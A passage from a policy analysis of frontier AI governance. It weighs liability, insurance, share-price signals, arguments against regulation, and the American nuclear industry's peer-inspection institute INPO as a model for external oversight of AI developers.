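Courts can hold a company to a higher standard than its competitors follow. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. If every AI developer dropped a cheap safeguard, a court could likewise find all of them negligent, which limits how far competition can lower the legal standard.

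Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that new regulation should leave this liability intact. Under California's law on approved auditors, an audit is relevant to a company's liability but does not determine it.

Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. This gives it at most 15 per cent of the financial incentive it should have to prevent the harm. Victims must also prove who caused the harm, and the people who approved the model may have left by then.

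Insurance could apply pressure earlier, because an insurer can charge a careless company more before anything goes wrong. Research that Kierans and colleagues summarise found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern risk, not only on whether they meet the minimum rules. But AI insurers have few past losses to base prices on. If they cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones, they will charge both the same, and taking more care will not lower a developer's premium.

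### Anthropic's shares after the delay

Anthropic's shares rose by 7 to 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the training delay in his essay. At $98.85 a share, the rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value.

Investors may have been reacting to something other than the delay. The same essay proposed rules that would also restrain Anthropic's rivals, which investors may have liked. Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and these could also have attracted buyers. The price was already volatile. Before the announcement, it had risen by 10 per cent or more, from below the $83 offer price the previous week to around $91.50.

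A better test would take many delays at several listed developers and compare each developer's share price movement with that of similar companies on the same days. Share prices would still reflect only part of the cost gradient. Anthropic must still pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, and a six-week delay to training has little effect on current sales. Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive postponed the company's listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects pressure from shareholders.

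### The case against regulation

Some opponents suspect that leading companies want rules that keep out smaller rivals. A yearly audit costing $20 million would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $200 million, but only about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in one quarter. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. His proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which reduces the burden on small firms but does less for a company just below the frontier that hopes to catch up.

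Opponents' most measurable argument is the rivalry with China. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers did not slow down, the delay of three and a half to five months that Lifland estimates would use up 29 to 83 per cent of that lead. Amodei would compensate with tighter controls on chip exports. Controls on American models can also drive away foreign customers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes this as a danger of the June order.

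Rules can also become outdated quickly. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with a ninth of the operations, and the presumption would not apply. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only after someone notices it. A general duty to prevent serious harm, of the kind Rasmussen favoured, would stay relevant for longer, but companies would be less certain what it required.

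Compliance can create false assurance too. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal procedures in Japan's nuclear industry coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI company could similarly pass every required test while staff ignored a danger that the tests did not cover. This is a good argument against relying on checklists, but it supports having evaluators inside companies, who can look for dangers that the checklists omit.

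### How American nuclear operators inspected each other

The American nuclear industry offers a precedent for companies policing each other. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and give the plant a rating from 1 to 5.

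The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its ratings of nuclear plants from the public but has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a poor rating embarrassed an executive in front of peers. The utilities' mutual insurer adds financial pressure by requiring its members to belong to INPO and taking the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

The utilities also had reason to care about each other's plants, because executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power across the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability, also gives utilities a direct financial stake. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute,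 with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

INPO's peer pressure depended heavily on the federal regulator, as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty, which stopped it from earning money. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board and blamed its executives, and the company's top two leaders soon left.

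Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the regulator had also tightened its rules, and utilities lose revenue whenever a reactor stops, so safer operation was often more profitable too. Inspections did not prevent every case of drift. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for about two decades, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a liner less than a centimetre thick.

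| What supported INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most utilities had their own territories, so they could share their failures without losing customers | Developers compete for the same customers and keep many safeguards secret |
| One accident threatened every operator, and all would share the cost | An accident might bring restrictions on everyone, but could also send customers to a rival |
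| A mutual insurer linked premiums to ratings | Developers have no comparable insurer or shared ratings |
| A regulator could close a plant under published rules | The government stopped two models without a published standard |
| Reactors changed slowly, so inspectors' experience stayed useful | New models arrive within months of each other |

A law could supply some of these conditions. It could require developers to pay into a common fund after an accident, as Price-Anderson does, and charge more to those with worse safety ratings. Competition is harder to remove. INPO could borrow staff from its members, but AI would need independent inspectors because those from rival companies would see valuable secrets.

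### Continuity, coverage and independence

| Measure | Acts continuously? | Covers every serious competitor? | Run by people outside the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, for disclosure | No; mainly large developers within the states' reach | Partly; developers write their own frameworks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Only developers that offer models in the EU | Partly; companies assess their own models |
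| Federal access before release | No; only around a release | Unclear | Partly; the government wants to stay ahead of China |
| June 2026 export controls | No; less than three weeks | No; one company | Partly, for the same reason |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, if Congress passes it | No; it would not bind Chinese developers at home | Yes, if evaluators and regulators are independent |
| White House accord | Yes, if companies carry it out | No; six American companies | Partly; external auditors and board committees |
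| Liability | The threat does, but courts act after harm | Only companies that courts can reach | Yes |
| Insurance | It could | Only if law or customers require it | Yes |
| Share prices | Yes, for listed companies | No | No; shareholders gain if their company wins |

Evaluators inside companies, backed by a regulator with the power to stop training, would provide the most continuity and independence. All the options share a weakness in coverage, which open-weight models make worse because nobody can recall them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

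Covering Chinese developers would require an agreement with China. Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. A hotline would not limit what either country builds, but each government could use it to learn about accidents its own developers have not yet had.
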